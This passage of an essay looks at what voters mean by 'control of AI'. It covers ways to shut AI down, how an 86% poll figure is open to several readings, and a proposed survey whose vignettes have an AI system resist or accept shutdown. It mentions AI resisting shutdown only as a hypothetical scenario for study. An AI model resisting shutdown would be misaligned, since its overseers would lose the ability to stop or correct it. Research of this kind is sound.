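- **Hardware:** Governments could license access to the specialized chips needed to train and run powerful AI, or require the chips to verify how people are using them.
- **The model:** A company could cut off users' access to a system or restrict what it can do without shutting it down completely.
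- **The data center:** Someone could cut the power or the network connection, or physically enter the building.

The three methods have very different costs and opponents. A chip-licensing system would affect every company that buys the hardware, while a developer can already cut off its own customers. Cutting the power to one building would not stop a copy running elsewhere. The 86% figure does not distinguish among the three, so a law that used any one of them could turn out to be unpopular.

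The question also left out who would control the switch. Most voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, but setting standards is different from having the power to shut down a service that millions of people use. Some of the 86% might change their minds if a president they disliked controlled the switch.

"Guaranteed" is the hardest word to interpret. Researchers don't know how to guarantee that a highly capable system will always accept shutdown, so the statement, taken literally, could mean that companies shouldn't build such systems until someone finds a way. A voter who takes it loosely may only want companies to install a reliable shutdown button. Many voters probably took it loosely, since most in the survey preferred guardrails to a ban.

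### Asking people what they mean

No published study appears to have asked a representative sample of the public what they mean by control of AI, though several come close. For *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026), researchers interviewed 50 people in Britain who had just visited a caravan containing an AI-controlled experience. They asked whether people would let AI control other parts of their everyday lives, whether they wanted to control which devices and data it could use, and whether they always needed human control to trust it. The researchers used their own meanings of control instead of asking participants for theirs, and their questions were mostly about the home. The participants also weren't a representative sample, since they were people who happened to be at two venues, and some worked in technology.

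In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 longer interviews with AI professionals about how people make sense of AI. Cave and colleagues asked members of the public to describe AI and to explain why they felt unable to influence it, which isn't the same as asking what it would mean to lose control of it.

A better study could begin with about 60 interviews with people of different ages, occupations and political views. The interviewer would read out the sentence "We could lose control of AI" and ask what the person pictures. The interviewer would then ask who "we" are, who or what would be in control instead, and whether people could get control back, but wouldn't mention shutdown, companies or extinction before the person did.

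Researchers could then ask a random sample of 3,000 adults the same open question. Two people would independently sort each answer into categories based on the interviews, without seeing the respondent's other answers. An answer could go in more than one category, since many people probably have a mixture of meanings in mind. This would give a rough estimate of how common each meaning is.

People may explain a word differently from how they use it, so the survey should also test their judgments. Each person would read one of four short stories, chosen at random, about a powerful AI system. The system accepts shutdown in two stories and resists it in the other two. In one story of each pair, an elected government can overrule the company that owns the system, and in the other nobody can. Everyone would then answer the same question, "Have people lost control of AI?"

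Suppose that 70% say yes when the system resists shutdown and 40% when it accepts shutdown, and that 60% say yes when nobody can overrule the company and 50% when the government can. These invented results would suggest that people care about both but think mainly of the machine, because the system's response to shutdown makes a 30-point difference and the government's power to overrule the company makes a 10-point difference. With 1,500 people on each side of a comparison, the margin of error for each difference would be about 4 points.

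In the last question, people would choose between two laws, assuming Congress could pass only one. The first would let a public authority overrule AI companies, and the second would require independent evidence that powerful systems accept shutdown. If people who pictured a takeover preferred the second and people who pictured distant institutions preferred the first, campaigners would know that the word "control" appeals to voters who want different things. If both groups chose the same law, the difference in meaning would matter less for that choice.
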